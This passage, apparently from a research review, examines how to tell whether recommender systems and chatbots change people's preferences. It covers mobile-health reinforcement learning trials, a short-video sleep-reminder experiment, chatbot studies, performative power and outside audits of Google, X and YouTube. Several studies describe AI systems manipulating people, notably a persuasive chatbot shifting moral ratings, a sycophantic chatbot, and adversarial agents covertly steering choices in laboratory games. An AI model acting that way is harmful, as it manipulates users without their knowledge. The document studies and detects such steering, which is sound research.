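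The total of 18 could easily be due to chance, since about 20% of the simulated trials produced at least that many. But 17 of the 18 had high scores, and no simulated trial produced that many high scores. This suggests that the agent had learned that suggestions helped many people. For 13 of the 18, the individual score was also hard to explain by chance. Ghosh and colleagues describe the method as exploratory, and they separated high scores from low ones to refine the first result.

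They used a similar test to check whether the agent had learned to respond to particular circumstances. This time they removed only one circumstance's influence on the simulated people.

| Circumstance | People whose forecasts consistently depended on it | More than chance would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| How much their steps at that time of day had varied over the past week | 39 of 60 | Yes |
| Whether they were at home or work | 7 of 12 | Yes |
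| How much they had used the app the day before | 4 of 43 | No |

The designers had expected app use to be informative, so the test gave them a reason to reconsider how they measured it. The test relies on the agent's simple model of how people respond, and it assumes that messages don't affect circumstances such as app use.

Passing the test doesn't mean that learning made people walk more. If suggestions help someone in nearly every situation, a fixed rule that always sends them would work for that person too. The trial's first week, when the agent sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25, is not a fair comparison because the app was still new to everyone. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for HeartSteps II, describes a trial in which every participant gets the app, so the trial has no separate group with fixed messaging.

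### Oralytics

The same question arises in Oralytics, the toothbrushing study described earlier. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on its first trial, which enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Everyone got an electric toothbrush and the app. The agent randomised every decision and updated a single policy each week from everyone's data. An engineering fault made some of that data unusable, leaving 72 people.

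The researchers applied the resampling test to 16 situations and highlighted three of them.

| Situation | What the agent seemed to learn | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of good brushing per session, few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | No |
| Morning, about 100 seconds, more recent prompts, app opened | Prompts don't help | No |
| Morning, about 28 seconds, more recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Yes |

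This is evidence that the agent learned something about when to send prompts, but not that people brushed better as a result. The paper leaves the effect on brushing to a separate, prespecified analysis. The trial also had no group with fixed prompts. In simulations based on the trial, learning one policy from everyone's data produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 seconds from learning a separate policy for each person, so personalising further would have gained nothing in a study of this length.

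Many prompts also came too late to work. The app sent them at fixed times based on when participants said they usually brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person brushed before the prompt arrived. Late prompts lower the measured average effect. If a prompt on time added 20 seconds of brushing and half of all prompts were late, the average effect would be only 10 seconds. An agent could wrongly conclude that morning prompts don't work, when they are just arriving after people have brushed.

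In a follow-up trial, the app predicts when each person will brush and adjusts the prompt time accordingly. In early results from 20 people, 58.8% of the adjusted times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants had given. This comparison may favour the new method because the app never used the participants' own times in this trial. If prompts influence when people brush, brushing will move closer to the times the app used. Gullapalli and colleagues could check for this by looking only at the periods when the app sent nothing, which should be about half of all periods.

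The trial will compare the whole app with standard dental instruction over 19 weeks, according to the clinical trial listing site Veeva. The app sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5, so the researchers can also estimate a prompt's immediate effect without the correction they would need if an agent learned whom to prompt. Neither comparison will show how much adjusting the timing of prompts adds, because no group gets prompts at fixed times.

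## Telling a changed person from a better-informed system

Suppose a video app shows a random half of its users a week of cooking videos, and two months later those users still watch more cooking videos than the rest. Because the app chose them at random, that week caused the difference, but it could have done so in at least three ways. The users may have acquired a taste for cooking videos. They may have liked them all along, and the week gave the recommender its first data on that preference. Or the app may still be offering them more cooking videos for some other reason, such as a promotion that nobody switched off.

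An acquired taste is a preference shift, because the person would now choose differently from the same options. In preference discovery, the recommender has only learned of a taste the person already had. As with Pinterest's engagement figures, the app's records look the same in both cases. Developers need to tell the two apart, for instance to penalise preference shift during training, as a later section describes.

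### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this question arises. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, wanted to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

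The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with a random 10% of users in the treatment group. The platform's recommender scores every video for each user and shows the videos with the highest scores. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the sleep clips' scores for treated users. This made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and the bonus stopped once the user had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group.

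During the campaign, 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, not lower, and total use was 2.18% higher. The effects lasted after the campaign ended. The table gives the difference between the groups in selected weeks. It uses weekly totals, so its first column differs slightly from the daily figures above.

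| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not detectable |
| Live-stream viewing | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

These effects are surprisingly large. Only about 16% of treated users received a clip because of the bonus. If the clips caused the whole effect, they raised those users' late-night use by about 93% during the campaign. A typical user receives around 400 videos a day, so the boosted clip was one of about 3,200 videos over the eight days.

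### The case for preference discovery

Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities will rarely show them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence to correct the mistake. The sleep clips broke this cycle by making the recommender show something it would normally have left out.

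The researchers describe the process with a simple model. Let θ be a user's true interest in celebrity content and m the recommender's estimate of it, both between 0 and 1. New data move the estimate a fraction ω of the way from m to θ. Because changing the policy is costly, the platform does so only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold Δ:

ω|θ − m| > Δ

Suppose θ is 0.6, m is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1. In an ordinary week the user sees few celebrity videos, so ω is only 0.2. The estimate would move by 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same. In the campaign week the data are more informative and ω is 0.5. The estimate moves by 0.2, so the user gets more celebrity videos even after the bonus ends. The user's interest is 0.6 throughout, so the model shows that discovery alone could produce a lasting effect. It can't show whether users' interests also changed, because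 it assumes θ is fixed.

The main evidence for this account is a change in what the recommender showed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of anime 2.5% higher. The share of videos about books was 2.4% lower, and the share about cars 1.8% lower. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

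Luo and colleagues also consider whether the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment. If so, treated users should have become more likely to watch the celebrity-related videos the recommender offered them. Their watch rates rose in most categories, however, and the size of the increase was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. The researchers take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at picking individual videos within each category.

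They also expected the campaign to matter most for users who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, since the recommender had the most left to learn about them. During the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two fifths of users with moderate earlier exposure, by 0.6% in the two least exposed fifths, and not at all in the most exposed fifth. These estimates fit the prediction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

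### Could the users have changed?

The evidence that the recommender's choices changed is strong, but it doesn't rule out a change in the users. If the campaign had given people a taste for gaming videos, they would have watched more of them, and the recommender, which learns from behaviour, would have shown them more.

The higher watch rates are also ambiguous, because the system could have chosen better videos or the users could have become keener to watch. Luo and colleagues say they "cannot fully exclude" the possibility that the celebrities strengthened users' connection to the platform. They point out that live-stream viewing did not increase, which makes a stronger attachment to the whole platform less likely, but users could still have become more attached to short videos.

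Some of the results fit a new habit of staying up late better than a discovered interest in celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's share of the feed was only 0.6% higher in the eight weeks after the campaign, a much smaller gain than gaming's. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get more gaming and anime because that is what it shows at 2 a.m. The effect on late-night use also outlasted any detectable effect on total use, whereas a discovered interest should have affected daytime viewing too. The habit explanation is only a possibility, because the estimates of total use are too noisy to rule out a small increase.

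One short clip seems unlikely to change someone's tastes for two months by itself. But if the recommender changed the feed in response, users then watched the new feed for eight weeks. The recommender may have discovered a mild interest and then strengthened it, in which case discovery and preference shift both contributed.

### Freezing the policy

Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the users and how much from the recommender, because the recommender kept learning in both groups. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning both whether each user gets the sleep clip and whether the recommender may learn from what that user does from then on. When it may not, its policy is frozen, and it keeps choosing videos as if the campaign had never happened.

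The table shows invented results for average minutes of use per day after the campaign.

| | Frozen policy | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|
| No clip | 60 | 60 |
| Clip | 61 | 66 |

With a frozen policy, the clip adds 1 minute. The recommender used nothing these users did, so that minute comes from a change in the users. When the recommender can learn, the clip adds another 5 minutes, which come from the change in its policy. An experiment without the frozen groups would show only a rise from 60 to 66 minutes.

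The group with an updated policy but no clip controls for ordinary learning, which might also increase use. If that group averaged 62 minutes, ordinary learning would account for 2 of the 5 minutes, and what the recommender learned from the campaign would account for the other 3.

The 5 minutes could come from better information about each user or from a feed that is better for everyone. To find out, the researchers could give some treated users a feed that the recommender had updated for a different treated user. If these users averaged 62 minutes, a better general selection of videos would account for 1 of the 5 minutes, and information about the individual user would account for the other 4.

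Freezing a recommender's weights may not stop the feed from responding to a user, because many systems also keep a profile of each user that changes with every video watched. The researchers would have to freeze this profile as well. A frozen recommender also becomes outdated as new videos arrive and interests change. To avoid this, the researchers could give each user in the frozen group the feed that the live recommender is choosing for a similar user who did not get the clip.

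The groups also have to be large. If daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,300 users per group for the 5-minute difference and about 56,500 for the 1-minute difference. A large platform could easily run an experiment of this size, but an academic laboratory could not.

### Giving everyone the same choice

Even if the 5 minutes come from the policy, preference discovery may not account for all of them. The updated feed might have given users new tastes over the following weeks, or the recommender might have detected a slight new interest and recommended videos to match. The researchers could check this by giving everyone the same choice test before the campaign, just after it and eight weeks later. For example, users could choose between a celebrity video and another video in each of 20 pairs. The researchers would pick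 the videos at random, without using the recommender.

Here are invented results for the share of pairs in which users pick the celebrity video. The last two rows are alternative results for the same group, whose members average 66 minutes a day in both.

| Group | Before | Just after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clip | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Clip, frozen policy | 30% | 32% | 30% |
| Clip, updated policy: preference discovery | 30% | 32% | 30% |
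| Clip, updated policy: preference shift | 30% | 32% | 38% |

If the share returns to 30%, the recommender has probably found a taste users already had. If it climbs to 38%, the new feed has changed what they choose. A single test straight after the campaign could not distinguish these two cases.

A different choice from the same options may still reflect new information. Someone who has discovered that a comedian is funny may pick that comedian's videos while wanting the same thing as before, to laugh. Similarly, players in the bandit game switched squares because their beliefs about the prizes had changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by using unfamiliar videos and letting people preview both before they choose.

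### Choosing between an AI and a person

Few studies of AI systems have used a full design of this kind, but some have given people the same choice before and after an interaction. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes of texting, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger next time. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

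Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human. Everyone had the same options and no system was choosing what to show, so the difference must come from a change in the people.

The paper presents this as a shift towards AI, but the numbers of people in each group suggest something else.

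| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the share of people who chose an AI, while talking to a person reduced it by about 17 points. The question before the conversation was about that conversation and the one after it was about a future experience, so these changes over time are less reliable than the comparison between groups. A third group that had no conversation would show how much each partner changed people's choices.

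The participants' beliefs about their options had changed. After talking to an AI, they rated the emotional support it offers 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale. After talking to a person, they rated strangers 1.23 points less judgemental. They may therefore still have wanted the same things, such as a sympathetic and non-judgemental listener, but changed their minds about who could provide them.

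Shi and colleagues also report a longer study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

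| Topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations tripled the odds of choosing AI at the end compared with non-personal ones (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), after adjusting for people's first answers. They also significantly reduced the odds of choosing a human. People who picked their own topics also became more likely to choose AI, but their decrease in choosing a human was not statistically significant. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, the results show the effect of what people talked about, not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

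### A chatbot with and without a memory

Chatbots can also become better informed about a user by remembering earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters in a study of 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, another's received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third's received a summary of a survey the person had completed beforehand. The chatbot without a memory is similar to a frozen policy, because it has no more information about the user on the fifth day than on the first.

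With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, by about 0.15 points on the rating scale (0.19 standard deviations), and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so the growing closeness did not depend on what the chatbot knew. Akbulut and colleagues attribute it to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

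Most of the other comparisons between groups also showed no significant difference. Personalisation did not significantly affect regret about sharing information, willingness to accept impossible suggestions from the AI, or comfort with asking a chatbot for advice. People in the groups with no memory and with conversation memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice after the study than before, similar to the lower social satisfaction among users of the sycophantic chatbot described earlier. The survey group did not show this decline, and its members ended up significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation, by 0.30 points.

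It is hard to vary only what a system knows. In one study, people whose chatbot had a memory said after the first session that they were less likely to take its advice than people whose chatbot had none, although there was nothing to remember yet. The chatbot with a memory had also been instructed to personalise its replies, and the other had not. A cleaner comparison would give both chatbots the same instructions and change only the summaries.

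### Moral judgements two weeks later

The chatbots in these studies were not trying to change what people wanted, but the one in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) was trying to change people's moral judgements. Fifty-three people rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scenario, they talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of them rated all eight scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

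The chatbot argued for a stricter judgement if the first rating was below 5 and for a more lenient one if it was above 5.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper reports a two-week change of 1.05 standard deviations for leniency. For strictness, it reports 2.27 standard deviations in the results and 2.07 in the abstract.

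The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move anyway (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the scenarios without persuasion into those with high and low first ratings. The ratings in neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings without persuasion fell, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, and the lasting effect is probably smaller than the table suggests.

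The immediate effect may also have come from thinking about the scenario for five minutes, which the people who chatted about pets did not do. The researchers could test this by choosing the direction of the argument at random, so that some people with high ratings would hear an argument for an even higher rating.

Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Talking to the persuasive chatbot shifted these ratings slightly at first, but had no overall effect on them two weeks later (p = 0.62). People had changed how they rated the acts without a consistent change in how they would respond to them, so the phrase "moral values" in the paper's title seems too strong.

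### What people say and what they choose

The studies of chatbots rely mostly on stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Economists often put more trust in revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose. The two can disagree even within one study. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's ratings of how intimate their conversations were did not differ between groups, but the conversation logs showed that the number of personal disclosures grew by about 0.25 per session when the chatbot had a memory, compared with 0.16 without one. This result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

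Records of behaviour also depend on the system, because people can only choose from what it offers. Users in the sleep-reminder experiment watched more at night when their feeds changed, but many of them might have sincerely said that they wanted to go to bed. Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as a better match for users' preferences, but they measured only use and acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare is an open question.

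A choice test is more informative when the choice has consequences. Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would talk to next time but did not arrange the conversation. If participants knew they would have to talk to the partner they picked, their answer would affect them, and they would have less reason to answer strategically, such as by asking for an AI in the hope of getting a human. Shi and colleagues mention such answers as a possible problem with their experiments.

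Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that people may also use a chatbot differently when they know someone is recording the conversation. Comparing randomised groups removes the part of these effects that is the same in every group. This does not help if people feel they should approve of whatever they have just tried, since each group has tried something different.

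Demand effects are a particular concern when people answer the same question minutes apart, as in the moral-judgement study. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. Asking participants what they thought the study was about would be a better check. Researchers could also put the later questions in an apparently unrelated survey and explain the connection afterwards.

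### Drop-out and follow-up

Drop-out can also look like a preference shift. If people who turn against a chatbot leave the study, those who remain will seem to have moved towards AI. The 28-day study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39%. Before their first conversations, 31.6% of the personal-topics group would have chosen AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would produce a gap that large between groups of roughly 330 only about once in a thousand times. Different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group, and adjusting for first answers may not fully correct for that. Drop-out was much lower in the five-day trial, where 9.75% of those who finished the first session did not complete all five, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups.

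More people drop out of longer studies, but in a short study a passing reaction can look like a lasting change. The right length depends on how quickly the effect fades and how often the system updates. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the effect on late-night use roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would take about three more months to fall below 1%. Two months of data are therefore not enough to distinguish a permanent change from a slow return to normal. Over longer periods people's goals also change for unrelated reasons, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so the control group has to stay in the study as long as everyone else.

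It also matters whether people are still using the system when researchers test them. Shi and colleagues asked their final question at the end of 28 days of daily conversations, when the latest one was still fresh in people's minds. Asking again a month after the conversations stopped could show whether the preference for AI persists.

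## Measuring a platform's influence from outside

A platform's own staff can hold out users at random or freeze a policy. Researchers and regulators outside the company usually can't change the algorithm, or even see it, but they can alter what appears on volunteers' screens, run accounts of their own, or analyse records of what people did.

| Method | What the outsider controls | What it can measure | What it misses |
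|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The order of items on volunteers' screens | How people respond to a different ranking | Items the platform never sent, and use of phone apps |
| Bots | What an account watches | How recommendations respond to behaviour | How people respond to recommendations |
| Behaviour logs | Nothing | Patterns in people's choices | What people would otherwise have done |

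A count of clicks on recommendations in a site's logs includes clicks from people who would have found the item anyway. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), such counts had put recommenders' share of a site's activity at roughly 10–30%, which probably overstates how much activity the recommenders cause.

### Performative power

A regulator may want to know how strongly a platform could influence people, whatever its algorithm is doing now. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as the largest average change in participants' data that the platform could cause with a given set of actions:

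P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of participants, and |U| is how many there are. F is the set of changes the platform could make, such as new ranking rules. For each participant u, z(u) is what they do now, and z_f(u) is the counterfactual, what they would do if the platform made change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula averages this distance over all participants, and "sup" takes the largest average across the changes in F.

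Suppose a video app has three users, and z is how many minutes of political videos each watches per day. The app could make three changes.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average distance | Change in average viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 20 | 30 | | |
| Larger previews | 13 | 20 | 36 | 3 | +3 |
| Political videos lower in the feed | 4 | 11 | 30 | 5 | −5 |
| New personalised ranking | 22 | 8 | 30 | 8 | 0 |

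The app's performative power is 8 minutes, because the new ranking moves Ana and Ben by 12 minutes each and Chloe by none. If F contained only the first two changes, the performative power would be 5 minutes.

An investigator who tested only the larger previews would learn that P is at least 3, because P is the largest effect and any single measured effect is a lower bound on it. A randomised test compares group averages, so it can also underestimate the average distance for the change it tests. For example, it would find no effect of the new ranking, because Ana's increase cancels Ben's decrease.

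The bound holds only if the platform could make the tested change for everyone and there is no interference between people, as in the randomised tests described earlier. Estimates also contain sampling error, so a cautious investigator would use the end of the confidence interval nearest zero.

Performative power compares people's behavior under the current algorithm with their behavior under possible changes to it, so it doesn't measure how they would behave without the platform. A platform can also have great power and never use it. Hardt and colleagues describe the measure as a way to flag situations that merit investigation, and note that concluding that a platform's power is harmful requires further argument.

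The measure also gives an upper limit on how much a company can gain by changing people. Hardt and colleagues prove that, compared with ordinary learning from existing data, steering can reduce a model's prediction error by at most a constant times P. This holds if F covers every model the company could deploy and the error changes smoothly with the data. When P is close to zero, a system trained to predict people can therefore gain almost nothing by steering them.

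Investigators can sometimes get a lower bound on P from existing research. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising, which estimated that an ad in the top slot earned 0.0048 more clicks per viewing than in the second slot. The search engine could swap the two ads, so P is at least 0.0048 clicks per viewing. The click rate in the second slot was 0.023, so moving up raised it by 21%.

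### Rearranging search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Google had moved rivals down the page and placed its own service in prominent boxes. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes affect clicks, without Google's help.

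The researchers wrote an extension for the Chrome browser and recruited 85 people they knew or could contact by email. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, applied it and revealed the page, all in about 40 milliseconds. It could leave the page alone, swap two of the top three ordinary results, hide the shopping boxes, hide both the shopping boxes and the ads, or hide both and swap the top two results. If someone repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. It recorded which position people clicked but not what they had searched for.

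Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers analysed 45,625 of them, leaving out each person's first four days, when participants might have been most conscious of taking part. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when it swapped places with the second result, a relative drop of about 44%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points, a relative drop of more than half. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average.

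Ads and boxes added to the effect. The researchers compared pages that showed them with pages where the extension had hidden them, using only searches for which Google had supplied a shopping box.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result to second place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads and move the result to second place | 66% |

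These figures are less certain than those for simple swaps because only roughly 1,500 clicks, or 3.2% of the total, came from such searches, and the researchers had to divide them among several arrangements.

To measure how much a rival website depends on Google, an investigator also needs to know how much of the site's traffic comes from Google's search engine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a thought experiment in which 80% of a site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If changing the results page removes 66% of clicks from the first position, and the effect on the second is a fifth smaller, a cautious figure for both is 0.8 × 0.66, or 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 70% and the effect on the second position are assumptions, so the example illustrates the calculation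 and isn't a finding about any real site.

The evidence that position affects clicks is strong, because the arrangement of every page was random. It is less clear how well the exact percentages apply to other people, since all the clicks came from 85 people the researchers recruited personally. The results for Bing are based on only about 600 searches.

The experiment also measures a short-term response. Because the arrangement changed from search to search, participants had little chance to notice that the top result had become less useful. If Google demoted good results permanently, people might scroll further or switch to another search engine, and the effect could shrink. A stronger intervention might have revealed these reactions but could also have driven participants away. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because the changes made the results noticeably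 worse.

### Reranking a social media feed

Researchers can also use extensions to measure effects on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which reordered them before they appeared.

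A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. The control groups used the same extension and had the same delay of about three seconds when they first opened the feed, but they saw posts in X's original order.

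The 1,256 people who completed the experiment used X normally for three days, then used their assigned feed for seven days. They rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the experiment and the day after it ended.

| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content seen, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
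| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth during the experiment | +3.24 points | −2.56 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the next-day changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes a small number easier to grasp, but nobody knows whether the changes lasted beyond that day. The intervals extend almost to zero, so the results show some performative power over these attitudes but don't measure it precisely. They are good evidence of the effect's direction, since the two experiments moved people in opposite ways.

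Participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those shown more reported more. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. A ranking can therefore change how people feel about their opponents without obviously changing the figures platforms usually track. There may still be smaller effects on engagement. People shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

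An extension can rearrange only the posts it has. The researchers couldn't access every post on X, so they took the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The extension also didn't work in the phone app, so they told people to use X only on the web. Anyone who also used a phone would have seen the ordinary feed there, which would weaken the measured effect. X's own algorithm kept running, so if people who saw fewer hostile posts also clicked on fewer, X may have begun to send them fewer. The result can therefore include the platform's response as well as the person's.

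All participants were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Bots that imitate people

A browser extension shows how people respond to a ranking, but a regulator may want to know what a platform recommends to particular kinds of users. The users of most concern may be too rare to recruit. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, replaced them with automated accounts that copied real viewing histories.

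The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. The researchers chose 125 users, of whom 93 watched a lot of far-right videos and 32 watched mostly centrist ones. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule. With repeats, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

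The researchers scored each video's politics by its channel, with zero in the centre and a standard deviation of 0.08. They subtracted the score of the videos a recommendation-following bot watched from the score of the videos the person had watched. A positive gap means the recommendations were less partisan than the person's own viewing.

| How the bot chose | Gap, after adjusting for earlier viewing |
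|---|---|
| First video in the sidebar | 0.029 |
| Random video from the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.016 |
| Random video from the top 15 on the homepage | 0.047 |

The gap was wider for people who watched more far-right content. For the first video in the sidebar, the gap grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so 30 such videos would widen it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

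In another experiment, bots that had watched far-right videos switched to watching videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 of these videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. A small share remained on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

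This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations, followed blindly, led to ever more extreme videos in early 2023. But people don't choose at random. Suppose three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will pick one of them 10% of the time, while a person looking for such videos can pick one every time. The recommender would look moderate on average while still supplying what that person wanted.

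The comparison also treats people's own viewing as a measure of their preferences. These people had been using YouTube with its recommender, so their histories include videos it suggested and reflect any tastes it helped form. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, the design would count that partisanship as the person's own preference, and a bot couldn't reveal the change because it has no tastes.

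Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results can't confirm or refute earlier claims of radicalisation. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Scoring whole channels also hides differences between their videos.

### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

A method that worked on logs alone could cover millions of people, because it wouldn't need volunteers, as extensions do, or accounts, as bots do. George, Iyer and colleagues propose such a method in *Attractor Inversion* (2026) for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people. They developed it on the two-armed bandit and the go/no-go task, the kinds of laboratory game in which Dezfouli's agents steered choices and caused errors.

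They fit a recurrent network with only four hidden units to people's choices and rewards. A network this small is easier to inspect than the larger ones researchers usually fit. One way to study it is to work out where its prediction would settle if the same event kept repeating.

That resting place is called a fixed point. A hot drink's fixed point is room temperature, where it stops cooling. In the bandit game, the repeated event could be a miss, which means choosing one square and winning nothing. Let L be the log-odds of a choice, so that zero means a 50% chance and positive and negative values favour opposite options. Suppose each miss halves L and then subtracts 0.12. Starting from 1, L becomes 0.38, then 0.07, then about −0.09, and it settles at −0.24, because halving −0.24 and subtracting 0.12 gives −0.24 again.

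George and colleagues found that the fixed point after repeated misses was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when an adversarial agent controlled the rewards. These are log-odds, equivalent to a 44% and a 75% chance of the same choice. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers conclude that the agents change how people respond to events in general, rather than nudging them one trial at a time.

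They also report that a person's fixed point at baseline predicted how susceptible they were to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent at baseline. Even if taken at face value, this correlation leaves almost two thirds of the variation in susceptibility unexplained, so the fixed point would only roughly predict how susceptible any one person is.

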